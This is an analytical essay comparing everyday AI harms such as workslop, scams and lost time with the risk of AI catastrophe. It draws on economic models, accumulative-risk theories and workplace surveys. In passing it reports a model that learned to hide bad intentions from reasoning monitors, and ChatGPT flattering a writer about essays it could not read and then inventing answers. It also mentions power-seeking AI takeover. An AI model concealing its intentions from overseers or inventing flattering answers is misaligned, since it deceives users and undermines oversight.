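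For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody acts, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1%, which is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

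As a benchmark, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount.

In Jones's model, spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. By his approximation, with his other main assumptions unchanged, this happens once the starting risk falls below about a third of 1%. So he doesn't show that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a huge budget. He also assumes that the first billion dollars spent is hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. If a few cheap projects are unusually effective, they might be worth funding even at a lower risk.

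The model doesn't include everyday harms. People in it choose only between safety and consumption, so the result is a reason to consume less, but not to take money from a fraud squad.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war over the coming century. The combined risk is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

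They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in three steps:

- A global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so in a population of 330 million the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
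- At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits would justify its cost even if we gave future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions conservative and think a 0.5-point cut in risk is more likely.

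Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. If the loss of those generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that counted future generations, because the most effective measures are justified without counting them.

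Most of the package has little to do with AI, which accounts for up to $10 billion of it. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, although nobody could check afterwards whether the spending had achieved it.

However, passing a cost-benefit test doesn't show that a project should come first. A $10 million scheme that prevented $30 million of fraud would also pass, and a government that applied the test consistently would fund both.

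### Guesses, tiny probabilities and known harms

Critics object that all these probabilities are guesses. No event has ever killed five billion people, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in one survey, machine-learning researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording, but they reply that the estimates don't need to be accurate, only above some low value. Few people would ignore a 1% chance that their plane will crash, and 80,000 Hours points out that even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two well-known critics of the case for expecting AI to seek power, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

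This is a good argument for spending some money on a risk despite its uncertainty, but it doesn't settle how much. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend is 15.8% if the starting risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5% and nothing if it is 0.1%. Informed people's estimates of the risk vary far more widely than those three values.

Another objection is that a very small probability of a vast loss can dominate any decision. A million future generations of eight billion people each would be eight million billion people. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all would save eight million lives in expectation, so it would rank above a project certain to save one million. Anyone could then win an argument about priorities by imagining a larger future. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept this arithmetic however small the probability.

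Jones's main results and Shulman and Thornley's calculation avoid the problem because they count only people alive now or soon. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth eight lives. The problem still partly applies to individuals, because one researcher can change the total risk only very slightly. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that one more person working on a problem that scores 24 points lowers existential risk by one in ten million. That person will almost certainly never know whether their work made a difference.

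People can reduce known harms with more confidence than they can reduce catastrophic risk. A bank can add a warning to its payment screen and count the frauds before and after, but nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction has fallen. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on global health, and that people disagree radically about what to do. Some safety work may backfire. When OpenAI penalised a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning, the bad behaviour continued and the model became better at concealing those intentions.

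80,000 Hours answers that a 10% chance of solving a whole problem is worth about as much as a certain cut of 10%, and that the stakes justify work with low odds of success. That is reasonable if the odds are merely low, but if nobody can tell whether a project lowers or raises the risk, the eight billion lives at stake are not a reason to pursue it. The objection also counts against work on some everyday harms. Researchers would struggle to show that they had prevented deskilling, so someone who prefers measurable results would choose fraud prevention over work on either deskilling or extinction.

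### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Priority would matter less if work on one kind of harm usually helped with the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, thinks measures against everyday or existential harms are mostly neutral or helpful for the other kind. He finds Hoes and Gilardi's result unsurprising, because telling people about one danger of a technology seldom makes its other dangers seem less frightening. Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, has said publicly that he was wrong to think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He points out that campaigners on both sides have benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

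Mowshowitz accepts that a fixed budget forces a choice, and that some remedies for present systems won't work on more capable ones. Removing biased text from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover. He sees sharper conflicts among the catastrophic risks themselves. Spreading powerful AI widely might stop one government or company from controlling it, but could also make a dangerous system harder to shut down.

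Preventing most wasted time overlaps little with preventing catastrophe. A firm that persuades its staff to read their reports before sending them hasn't made extinction less likely. The overlap is larger when the fault lies in the AI system itself. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for feedback on her essays, and it praised them lavishly although it couldn't open the links. It apologised when she found out, then went on inventing answers. The everyday harm was her lost time, but 80,000 Hours uses her case to illustrate how training that rewards pleasing answers can teach a system to deceive, which is one reason to fear losing control of AI.

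## The view that small harms add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers reject the choice between everyday harms and catastrophe because they think the first can lead to the second. They argue that small harms wear down the trust and institutions a society needs in an emergency, until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument, but the last ones, from a weakened society to permanent collapse, are conjecture. The argument is also stronger for damage to trust and institutions than for wasted time.

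### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the chance of one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a machine whose goal is making paperclips and which takes over the world's resources to make more. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which interact and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the way individually trivial greenhouse gas emissions together change the climate.

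She calls her scenario, set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Civilisation still stands, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people riot. Years of fabricated news have divided them so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. Because each country is absorbed in its own crisis, nobody coordinates a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

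Few of the harms in this scenario are everyday ones. Mass unemployment and constant surveillance are large harms, and a blackout across three continents would be a catastrophe on its own. The small harms, such as individual break-ins and fake stories, matter mostly because they make recovery harder. The scenario therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that enough small harms could leave society unable to survive a disaster it would otherwise have survived.

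Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis becomes global. Covid is good evidence that shocks spread, but societies recovered from it, so it provides little evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

### Bales's polycrisis model

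A polycrisis is a group of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

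The harms he discusses are cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of dangerous weapons, accidents, falling wages and employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He assumes that, at first, many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. So the model is meant to apply even if the paperclip machine is impossible.

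Most of the argument depends on the second claim. Bales believes it mainly because some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. Suppose a government team can investigate 100 computer security reports a day. If AI causes 60 real attacks a day, the team can investigate them all, and it could do the same with 60 false alarms. If it gets both, 20 reports a day go uninvestigated, and the backlog reaches 600 after 30 days.

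Bales describes four ways in which this capacity could shrink. Drawing on Peter Turchin and others, he argues that unemployment and inequality leave some people frustrated that they can't get elite positions, and that these people can then find popular support for overthrowing the existing elite. The resulting conflict weakens the state. Responding to cyberattacks or new weapons also uses up staff and money, as Covid did in Britain, where health services had little spare capacity at the peaks. A run of disasters can leave people too tired and defeatist to respond well. Rich people can avoid many harms by paying for private hospitals or gated communities, so they may have less reason than others to act, though they have the most power to. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what the problem is.

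From there he sees three routes to existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control of the world. Competition could push people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue crude targets such as GDP. Or a power-seeking AI system could more easily take over a divided and exhausted society.

Bales claims to have shown only that the risk of such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that the catastrophe is more likely than not, or even that the risk calls for action. He also deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. In footnotes he acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation of AI, that AI might make governments more capable, and that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. This is a reasonable way to describe a danger, but it means that the model can't be used to estimate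 how likely the catastrophe is.

### Overload and everyday reliance

Lahlou (2025) gives wasted time and attention a larger role in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*. Lahlou argues that people, institutions and governments increasingly face more information and complexity than they can process, and that AI adds to the load. Overloaded institutions then govern AI badly, which overloads them further. Lahlou cites Ben Green's finding that rules requiring officials to oversee algorithms fail when the officials lack the capacity to do so. The public may also suffer from "existential fatigue", in which people stop thinking about risks that seem remote. A society in this state would be poorly placed to decide how much risk to accept from advanced AI.

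The mechanism is believable, but the paper relies on existing literature and doesn't measure overload. Lahlou traces the worry to Alvin Toffler, who warned of "future shock" in 1970. Without a measure, it is hard to tell whether governments are more overloaded now than they were then. Lahlou accepts that AI could also reduce overload.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that needs no blackout or other trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and workers lose the power to strike. Humans could eventually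 become unable to influence what happens to them, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

On this view, everyday reliance on AI contributes to catastrophe by changing culture. People turn to AI for companionship, advice, therapy, news and entertainment, often sensibly, because it offers patience and attention that other people can't always give. As more of social life passes through AI, anyone who opts out misses more of it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that such a culture is not obviously bad in itself, but they think people would be less able to steer it or to get rid of harmful ideas. Society has slowly developed what they call cultural "antibodies" against spam and social media addiction, but they fear that AI will produce new and subtler versions of these problems faster than people can learn to resist them.

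Much of this reliance isn't an everyday harm, since the user may lose nothing. It also depends on AI working well, and a firm whose staff have to repair bad chatbot reports, or workslop, has a good reason to keep those staff. The economic version of the path has even less to do with small losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws it as a flowchart from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive, and none of these steps requires slop or petty fraud.

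### From a flooded inbox to an ignored warning

The argument is easier to judge one step at a time. For example, a public health agency might ask doctors to email it about unusual illnesses. If AI fills the inbox with plausible messages, a real warning could go unread. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites relevant experiments in which even brief phone notifications made people worse at the task they were doing.

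| Link | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI makes convincing messages cheaper, so the agency gets more of them | Bales cites studies in which language models helped with phishing emails | Good evidence on cost; the number of extra messages will vary |
| 2. Staff give each message less attention | The notification experiments that CFG cites | Some evidence, but from individuals and not agencies |
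| 3. They miss a warning that they would otherwise have acted on | Lahlou's general argument about overload, with no count of missed warnings | Conjecture |
| 4. A containable outbreak spreads and overwhelms the government | Covid's effect on British hospitals, which Bales describes | Evidence that outbreaks use up capacity, but not that a missed email would cause one |
| 5. A second emergency strikes, and society never recovers | Kasirzadeh's scenario | Conjecture |

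Suppose the first two links hold. If each of the other three has a one-in-two chance of following from the one before, the chance of catastrophe is one in eight, but if those chances are one in ten, it is one in a thousand. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. Even the correct figure would overstate AI's contribution, because officials also missed emails before chatbots existed.

The agency could probably prevent the second step in the chain by giving doctors a separate, verified address. Lahlou and Bales could answer that they are worried about thousands of overloaded institutions, and that fixing one inbox doesn't help the rest. That is fair, but they then need evidence that institutions in general are getting worse at responding to warnings.

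### Objections and replies

Most small harms probably stay small. Kasirzadeh accepts in a footnote that not every social risk from AI has existential implications. Her comparison with greenhouse gases suggests that the ones that might are those whose effects last. Carbon dioxide builds up because it stays in the air. Distrust, lost skills and empty savings accounts can also persist and make the next problem worse. But a wasted morning doesn't make the next one any more likely to be wasted. If a million workers each lose a morning, the total loss is large, but it doesn't leave society weaker.

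Defenders of the accumulative view can reply that a harm may look minor until a system is close to a threshold. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators in different sectors to share data and look for early warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves the thresholds to future research. Until someone specifies them, the hypothesis will be hard to test, because years without a collapse could mean that society is coping or that it is slowly weakening.

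Societies also tend to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model only the feedback that makes risks worse, not the feedback that limits them. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk shows temporary recoveries, but neither paper has much about organised resistance. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. He also expects countries to be affected differently. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control over companies could both slow or soften the effects of AI, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

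Kulveit and colleagues answer part of this well by pointing out that strikes work because employers need workers, and that revolutions can succeed because soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders. If AI replaces the workers, soldiers and police, people lose the means they used to correct course in the past. One safeguard can also weaken another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that survived can look back on their narrow escapes. He also doesn't expect resistance to be peaceful or certain to succeed.

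This answer is strongest for a future in which AI does most of the work. The objection still looks right for today's everyday harms, because employers need their staff and an agency can change how it receives email. Small harms may even help people prepare for larger ones, as Carlini hopes.

The last objection is that everyday harms matter morally even if they never lead to disaster. A pensioner who loses $200 to a scammer has been wronged and has lost the money, whether or not civilisation later collapses. People who take such harms seriously only because they might lead to collapse would also have to drop their case if they learned that society was more resilient than they had feared.

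People who hold this view can mostly avoid the problem by counting a harm both for its own sake and for what it might lead to. Lahlou says reducing overload would improve life now and help with later risks. CFG treats the loss of people's ability to think and cope for themselves as a harm in its own right, even when they freely chose and enjoyed each step.

Either the direct harm or the added risk of catastrophe could be larger. If workslop costs the world $100 billion a year and each life is valued at $10 million, the direct cost is equivalent to 10,000 lives a year. With eight billion people alive, workslop would do more harm through extinction risk only if it raised that risk by more than about one in 800,000 each year. Nobody knows whether it raises the risk by that much, or at all.

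## The view that these are ordinary costs society will absorb

Everyday harms from AI could be real and unfair but still be the kind that any useful technology brings. People who take this view expect firms, regulators and users to learn to cope with bad AI output, much as they did with spam. They add that AI saves time as well as wasting it. The evidence supports them fairly well on time at work, where users report real savings and nobody has found a large fall in pay. It supports them less well on attention, where losses are hard to trace. Also, the people who benefit from AI are often not the people it harms.

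### AI as normal technology

The fullest statement of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will bring large changes, but over decades and under human control. Researchers can invent a new method suddenly, but it takes time for companies to build products with it, for people to start using them, and for organisations to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

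If AI spreads that slowly, people have time to notice a harm and respond before it is everywhere. The delays come from people and organisations, so the argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Surveys of American workers fit this argument so far. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, but AI assisted with only 6.3% of work hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers used it, though in most of those occupations fewer than half did.

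However, the way offices adopt AI is a poor guide to how criminals adopt it. A scammer who wants to send better fake delivery texts doesn't have to redesign a factory or persuade a compliance department. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI.

People who hold this view think the main defences against misuse belong at the points where an attack reaches its target, rather than in the model. A courier and a fraudster could send a chatbot the same request for a persuasive email about a late parcel, so a rule strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the courier. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. Defenders developed them over decades against human criminals, and can now use AI to improve them.

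Narayanan and Kapoor generally recommend building resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. Governments and companies would prepare to limit damage instead of trying to foresee and prevent all of it. This could include setting up early warning systems, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger safety nets for people who lose out, and suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.

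The claim that society will absorb these harms goes further than Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, large-scale harms short of catastrophe, such as polluted information and lost trust, become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that they should have said more clearly that resilience is also meant to address diffuse harms. They noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

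They also concede that markets and regulators have handled social media badly. When a self-driving car hits someone, the company responsible is easy to identify, and the robotaxi company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. But it is hard to show that a particular social media feed made a teenager unhappy. By the same reasoning, society should adapt much faster to fake delivery texts than to people spending forty minutes watching AI-generated flood videos.

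### How much time AI saves at work

National surveys suggest that AI saves a modest amount of working time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports on an American survey that asks people who used AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. With non-users counted as saving no time, the savings came to 2.2% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. On a 40-hour week, that is an average of about 53 minutes per worker.

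For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025, asking about each of their main tasks separately. Recent users of generative AI saved 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged over the whole workforce. About half of the users saved almost nothing, and a few lost time. People who saved more time did not produce more, so Suh and Oh conclude that most of the gain became leisure on the job. That leisure still benefits workers, though their employers may not like it.

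Danish data offer a check on what workers say. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. Their updated study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users and, two years after the release of ChatGPT, could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours.

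This suggests that chatbots had neither transformed nor ruined these jobs. Workers may still have wasted time, because an extra hour that a salaried worker spends repairing a report often doesn't appear in the records. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common. 85% of the Danish users said they put saved time into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks, which is hard to reconcile with the Korean conclusion about leisure.

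People can also be wrong about how much time AI saves them. In data from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR began a larger experiment that August but considers the results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most, so the new figures likely understate its benefits. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier experiment.

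### What chatbots are worth to their users

Time saved at work leaves out the recipe, the tax question and everything else that people ask a chatbot at home. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, therefore measured willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The total for the country is then

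$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The newest estimate in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, at $183 billion for July 2026. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Individual valuations had slipped slightly since March, but there were more users.

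The median user in March wanted only about $11 to give up a chatbot. If everyone valued AI at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, so a minority of users account for most of the benefit. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. But some people turned down even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that, so the true average could be higher.

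The more serious gap for a comparison with everyday harms is that the estimate covers only users and leaves out externalities, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. A scammer who would want $500 to give up his chatbot for a month would add $500 to the total, with nothing subtracted for his victims' losses.

People may also pay for a product they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) showed this in experiments with American college students on TikTok and Instagram. Students were willing to pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok, according to Brookings, and this was partly to avoid being left out. The two apps made students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use them. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues have since surveyed 25 product markets in *Non-User Externalities* and found such harms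 to be pervasive.

Chatbots could work in a similar way. A job applicant might prefer a world in which nobody used AI to write cover letters, but start using it once his rivals do. He would then ask for a lot of money to give it up, and the survey would count that amount as a benefit.

### Gross and net harm

Gross harm is everything people lose because of AI, and net harm is what remains after subtracting what AI saves them. A count of wasted hours measures only gross harm. Judging whether people would be better off without AI also requires a count of the hours it saves.

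Suppose a company's 1,000 employees each work 40 hours a week and together spend 500 hours a week repairing AI-written work. If AI also saves 2.2% of their total hours, as the American survey suggests, it saves 880 hours, for a net gain of 380. If the repairs took 1,000 hours, the company would have a net loss of 120 hours, even if every employee who reported saving time had done so.

The American survey can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Bick and colleagues ask only about the user's own hours, so their calculation omits the time coworkers spend on the user's output. The lowest available answer is "less than 1 additional hour", so someone whom AI slowed down can't report it.

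Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, report both time saved and time lost to AI, from a survey of 412 employees at the software company JetBrains. Technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week. In the wider group, 55% of those who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Taken at face value, the time saved is about six times the time lost.

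This is a rough comparison of a median for one group with a mean for another, at a company that sells AI coding tools. Self-reports can also be wrong about whether AI saves any time at all. Developers in METR's early experiment thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The survey also leaves out time spent fixing errors that nobody has found yet. But the reported savings would have to be about six times the real savings before the reported losses cancelled them out. This is the best reason to doubt that wasted time outweighs the benefits of AI for a firm like JetBrains.

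### Who gains and who pays

If AI produces a net gain, the people who benefit could compensate those who lose and still be better off, but they seldom do. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads handled suspected AI material, compared with 50% of other staff, yet the leads reported no more benefit from AI than anyone else. In Denmark, chatbots created extra work for 4% of workers who had never used one, and for 10% of teachers who had never used one. Most of the teachers' extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI, which may save a student more time than it takes from the teacher.

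An average can also hide serious losses. If 990 people each gain $50 and ten people each lose $3,000, the average gain is $19.50 per person, which doesn't help the ten. Someone who thinks these are ordinary costs can answer that cars and email also harmed some people, and that the remedy is to compensate those who lose. This is a good answer when a person loses a job or a bank can refund a fraud, but it is hard to see who would compensate the teacher for a lost evening.

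Adapting takes work too. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. If a company gives each of its 10,000 employees an hour of phishing training every year, the training takes up about five years of one person's full-time work, whether or not anyone clicks a bad link. Some of the effort is mental. Among technical users of coding agents at JetBrains, 51% said the agents reduced their cognitive load, but 31% said they increased it. One user wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired."

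Those with more money may also be able to adapt faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and repair them first. A software company can do that, but a pensioner can't test which story about her grandson would fool her. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used free program, faced a flood of AI-written bug reports without a large company's staff to sort them. Suh and Oh found that AI use in South Korea rose with income and education. If access to defensive tools follows the same pattern, total losses could fall while the people least able to bear them suffer a growing share.

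### Signs that adaptation is failing

The view that society will adapt is of little use unless some observation could count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking how quickly people adopt new AI applications, and the balance between attack and defence in each field. A rise in scam texts wouldn't show that adaptation was failing, because filters might stop them all. Fraud losses could also fall without adaptation working, because the extra spending on prevention might exceed the savings. If losses fell from $100 million to $80 million a year while spending on prevention rose from $50 million to $90 million, the total cost would rise from $150 million to $170 million.

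A better measure is losses plus the cost of defence. If society is adapting, this total should rise when criminals get a new tool and fall as defences spread. If it kept rising for several years after good defences were available, or fell only for people who could afford them, the optimists would be wrong about fraud.

To track time at work, researchers could ask a national sample both JetBrains questions every year. If the hours people spent on other people's AI output grew faster than the hours AI saved, society would be failing to adapt. On a smaller scale, if Danish schools are adapting, the share of teachers who don't use AI but have extra work should fall below 10%, or schools should be giving those teachers time to do it.

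Some forms of adaptation would make these figures look better than they should. An organisation that closes its public inbox no longer spends time on AI-written messages, but it also stops hearing from people with useful information. There is no comparable figure for lost attention, since a person who loses an hour to a feed doesn't file a complaint or ask for a refund. Society could fail to adapt to that loss for years before anyone could prove it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of social media suggests.

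## Time lost at work to other people's AI output

Office workers lose time to poor AI-written work from colleagues. In a representative American survey, 38% of desk workers had received some, and these recipients spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. Averaged over all desk workers, that is less than 1% of working time, well below what users say AI saves them. But these figures are people's guesses about their own time, and they leave out both undiscovered errors and the delay to everyone else's work while a colleague repairs a bad report. In theory, that delay can grow even as the average task gets quicker.

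### The workslop survey

Researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed said they had received workslop in the past month. Workers spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. From these times and respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 workers.

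Just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025), while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them and 16% from people above them. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* reports that 42% of recipients thought the sender less trustworthy afterwards, and a third had told a teammate or manager about it.

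The two cost figures contradict each other if every employee loses $186 a month:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees ≈ $22.3 million a year

According to ITPro, the difference arises because the researchers assumed that workslop affects 41% of staff, and 41% of $22.3 million is about $9.2 million. So $186 is the monthly cost for each affected worker, and the average over the whole staff is about $76. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, however, lists the $186 as the "monthly cost per employee". A manager who multiplied that figure by the size of her workforce would get more than twice the right total.

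The $186 also can't be the cost of one incident, because the average respondent would then earn about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year. Two incidents a month at about $48 an hour would give the same total and are much more plausible.

### What the question counted

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the survey's main question, which asked about work that respondents believed to be AI-generated and that looked complete but was "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". Because of the "and/or", a useful report counts if the sender seems to have put in too little effort. The question also suggested that the work might have been too long, fancy or different in tone from usual, so someone who simply dislikes the way chatbots write could honestly report a lot of workslop.

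Respondents also had to guess which work came from AI. They probably blamed AI for some bad human writing, and they couldn't report AI errors they didn't notice. About 10% said workslop made the sender seem more creative, capable or trustworthy, so Collins suspects that some people answered carelessly.

His main objection is that AI may not have caused all of the lost time. Colleagues sent each other bad reports long before chatbots, and he thinks he would easily have spent more than two hours a month fixing them. Someone who sends lazy AI work might otherwise have sent lazy work of his own. Suppose an employee spent three hours a month repairing her colleagues' work before AI and now spends four, two of them on AI output. AI has added one hour, although she would truthfully report spending two hours on AI output.

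Collins also complains that nobody asked respondents about good AI work they had received or time they had saved. This is a strong objection to the article's headline, which said workslop was "destroying productivity". It matters less if the survey is only meant to measure gross harm, since other surveys can measure the benefits.

BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. Its page puts the cost figures above a pitch for a platform that "turns AI investments into real performance gains", and a high cost for workslop makes that platform easier to sell. This is a good reason to want independent researchers to replicate the result, though it doesn't show that anyone distorted the numbers, and Stanford researchers took part in the work.

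### Later surveys

The academic version comes from the same research team. Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Workslop*, report on a representative survey of 962 full-time American desk workers. This time 38% had received workslop, and the work of reading, discussing, revising or redoing it cost them about 3.4 hours a month. With a working month of 173 hours, that is 2% of a recipient's time. Across all desk workers, including those who received none, it comes to

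0.38 × 3.4 hours ÷ 173 hours ≈ 0.75% of working time

That is about a third of the 2.2% saving in the American survey described earlier, though the two surveys covered different groups of workers.

In the academic survey, 52.7% admitted sending at least some workslop, a larger share than had received any. In the 2025 figures that Axios reports, only 18% of AI users admitted sending "unhelpful, low effort or low quality" material. The gap probably has more to do with wording than with behaviour, so these percentages should be treated as rough estimates.

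Liebscher and colleagues found that people were more likely to send workslop if they had high trust in AI, had little say over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or felt unsafe speaking up at work. These are correlations, but they make sense together. An employee whose boss expects him to use AI, and who is afraid to admit that the result is poor, has good reason to pass it on. Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’* also links its spread to companies that push their staff to use the tools.

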